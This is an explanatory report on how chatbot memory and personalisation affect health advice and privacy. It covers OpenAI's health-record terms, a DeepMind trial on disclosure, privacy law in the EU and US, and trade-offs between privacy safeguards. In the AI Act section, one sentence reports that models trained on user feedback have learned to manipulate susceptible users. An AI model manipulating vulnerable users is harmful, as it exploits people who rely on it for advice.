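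OpenAI still says in the notice that it will not train on the synced records themselves, use them to target advertisements, or sell users' personal data. The help page also ruled out targeting advertisements with conversations that use the records, but the notice does not repeat that promise. If a user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything from the records that already appears in a conversation remains until the user deletes the conversation.

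### Does personalisation make people share more?

A chatbot that remembers people may also lead them to reveal more. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots: one with no personal information, one given summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and one given a summary of a questionnaire the person had filled in. The 992 people who completed the trial talked to their chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

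The researchers counted the pieces of personal information that participants shared. The count rose in all three groups, but about 60% faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Over the whole trial, the count averaged 3.34 in that group and 3.04 in the group whose chatbot had no personal information, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The groups did not differ in how much they thought they had disclosed. If the effect is real, people may reveal slightly more to a chatbot with memory without noticing. The extra information could make the chatbot's advice safer, but the company would also have more personal information to store.

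After only one day, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. Such dislike can't fully explain the result, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that its instructions to personalise may have changed how it responded.

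Willingness to take advice rose in every group, and fastest in the questionnaire group, but the trial's estimates show about half of that group's initial gap remaining on the fifth day. In the earlier British trial, by contrast, people followed personalised advice more often, perhaps because GPT-4o also had their answers about the problem.

In a final task about new uses for a household object, neither personalised group accepted more of the AI's impossible suggestions. The group with memory accepted more of the plausible ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis. The task is also a poor guide to how people respond to wrong medical advice, because accepting a bad suggestion in it harms nobody.

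After five days, people whose chatbot had memory and people whose chatbot had no personal information became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, while the questionnaire group showed no such decline. This result may matter more for safety, because if the same thing happens with health advice, some users may lose the second opinion that would have caught an error.

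The three groups did not differ in how creepy they found the chatbot or how much they regretted sharing information. But before the first conversation, the researchers excluded 82 people for leaving many questions blank or giving nearly uniform answers, and this may have removed some of the most private people. The chatbots also used only facts that participants had stated, so the trial can't show how people would react to a guess about an eating disorder.

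### Do privacy fears stop people from asking?

There is little direct evidence that privacy fears stop patients from asking chatbots about their health. Khairat, Mehraby and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American cancer survivors for *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, and privacy was one of their main concerns. The survivors also complained that chatbots gave general answers that didn't fit their diagnosis. A chatbot would need more of their medical details to fix this, which could make the privacy problem worse. The interviews don't show that privacy concerns kept the survivors from asking questions.

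Evidence from ordinary medical care suggests that some people would withhold information because of privacy concerns. *Concern about security and privacy, and perceived control over collection and use of health information* (Agaku, Adisa and colleagues, 2014) found that about 12% of American adults had withheld information from a healthcare provider because of concerns about security or privacy. People might be more open with a chatbot because it can't look shocked, or less open because a company runs it.

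Adaptation could make some users less safe if fear of being profiled leads them to hide relevant facts. Suppose 12% of users respond to a chatbot's memory by hiding something important, and this doubles their risk of harm. If everyone started with the same risk, adaptation would have to cut the other users' risk by about 14% to keep total harm the same. Researchers could measure the real effect by randomly assigning people different privacy settings and counting how many ask about an embarrassing symptom or mention a sensitive diagnosis.

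### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including data about health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Companies may process such data only under certain exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. The case, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain people's declarations of interests to be published. The declarations named each person's spouse or partner, which could reveal the person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or the company was trying to obtain it.

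A chatbot's note of a "possible eating disorder" would therefore probably count as health data even if it was wrong. A note of "low literacy" probably would not, because reading ability isn't a medical condition. It would still be personal data, which the user could ask to see and correct.

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have excluded many guesses. The Commission dropped that change from the published proposal, so guesses would remain covered.

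Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they seriously distort a person's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban addresses exploitation rather than privacy, and it applies even if nobody intended the effect. This matters because models trained on user feedback have learned to manipulate susceptible users without being told to.

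The ban does not stop a chatbot from recognising vulnerable people in order to protect them. It also doesn't cover every vulnerability. The Commission's guidelines say that loneliness, which anyone can experience, is not in itself a specific social or economic situation. The ban doesn't list low health literacy either, although it often accompanies poverty or old age.

### American law

The main American health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects data held by healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, but it doesn't cover most consumer chatbots. In Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology points out that the United States also has no general privacy law. When a patient connects hospital records to ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects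 the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's. OpenAI offers separate products for hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance.

Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told The Record that ChatGPT is bound only by its "own disclosures and promises". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers by breaking such promises. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the commission accused it of sharing users' health data with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. But a company can change its promises, as OpenAI has done with its rules on medical records.

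Some states go further than federal law. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers consumer health data held by companies outside HIPAA. It explicitly includes health information that an algorithm infers from data unrelated to health. Companies generally need consent to collect such data, unless the collection is necessary to provide something the consumer has requested, and they need separate consent to share it. Consumers can sue companies that violate the law. OpenAI accepts that some information in its health feature may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

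The exception for requested services could cover a good deal of adaptation. A chatbot could reasonably infer kidney disease from a list of medicines to answer a question about ibuprofen. Keeping that inference after giving the answer would be harder to justify as necessary.

Both the GDPR and Washington's law rely heavily on consent, which works worst for some of the people adaptation is meant to help. Someone who struggles with a medicine label is unlikely to understand a privacy notice, and someone in pain may agree to anything to get an answer.

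### What each safeguard gives up

Companies can protect users' privacy in several ways, but each can make wrong advice harder to prevent.

| Safeguard | How it protects privacy | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on the user's device | The company never receives the conversation | The quality of the largest models |
| Keeping nothing after the conversation | Old guesses can't leak or spread | Facts the user forgets to repeat |
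| Removing personal details from messages | The model has fewer clues | Facts that a safe answer may need |
| Showing users an editable profile | Users can find and correct wrong guesses | Warnings that a user decides to delete |
| Using only facts the user agrees to share | The system doesn't need to guess | Protection for people who don't know or admit they are at risk |

Processing on the user's device gives strong privacy, but phones can run only fairly small models. In MIRA, the choice of model mattered more than the user's wording, so a user with low literacy who switched to a weaker model to avoid profiling could easily get worse answers.

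Users in the four-country study of ChatGPT histories had often revealed relevant health facts in earlier conversations, and a chatbot that kept nothing would have to ask for them again. Deleting only the guess about a user's vulnerability would achieve little if the company kept the conversation, because a model could later make the same guess from the text.

An editable profile helps only if it shows the information the model is using. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a dashboard that estimates what an open Llama 2 model has inferred about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates come from simple classifiers trained to read the model's internal activity. Users could see the estimates during the conversation and change them, which altered the model's later answers.

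In a study with 19 people, users valued seeing the model's assumptions about them on a dashboard and felt more in control. Such a dashboard could reveal that a chatbot had started simplifying its answers because it had classified the user as a school leaver. ChatGPT's memory summary can't do this reliably, because it shows stored information and may leave out other factors that shaped an answer.

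TalkTuner covered only four attributes, and its classifiers can misidentify what the model has inferred about a user. A display that included health could also reveal a user's condition to people nearby. A teenager hiding an eating disorder might not want a parent to see it on a shared computer, and could delete the warning.

A chatbot can avoid some of these problems by asking permission before it saves health information. For example, it could ask everyone with a sore knee about blood thinners and kidney disease, but use the reply only in that conversation unless the person agrees to have it saved. This would still miss people with undiagnosed kidney disease. To help them without collecting any personal information, the chatbot can explain in every answer about ibuprofen who should have a kidney test before taking it regularly.
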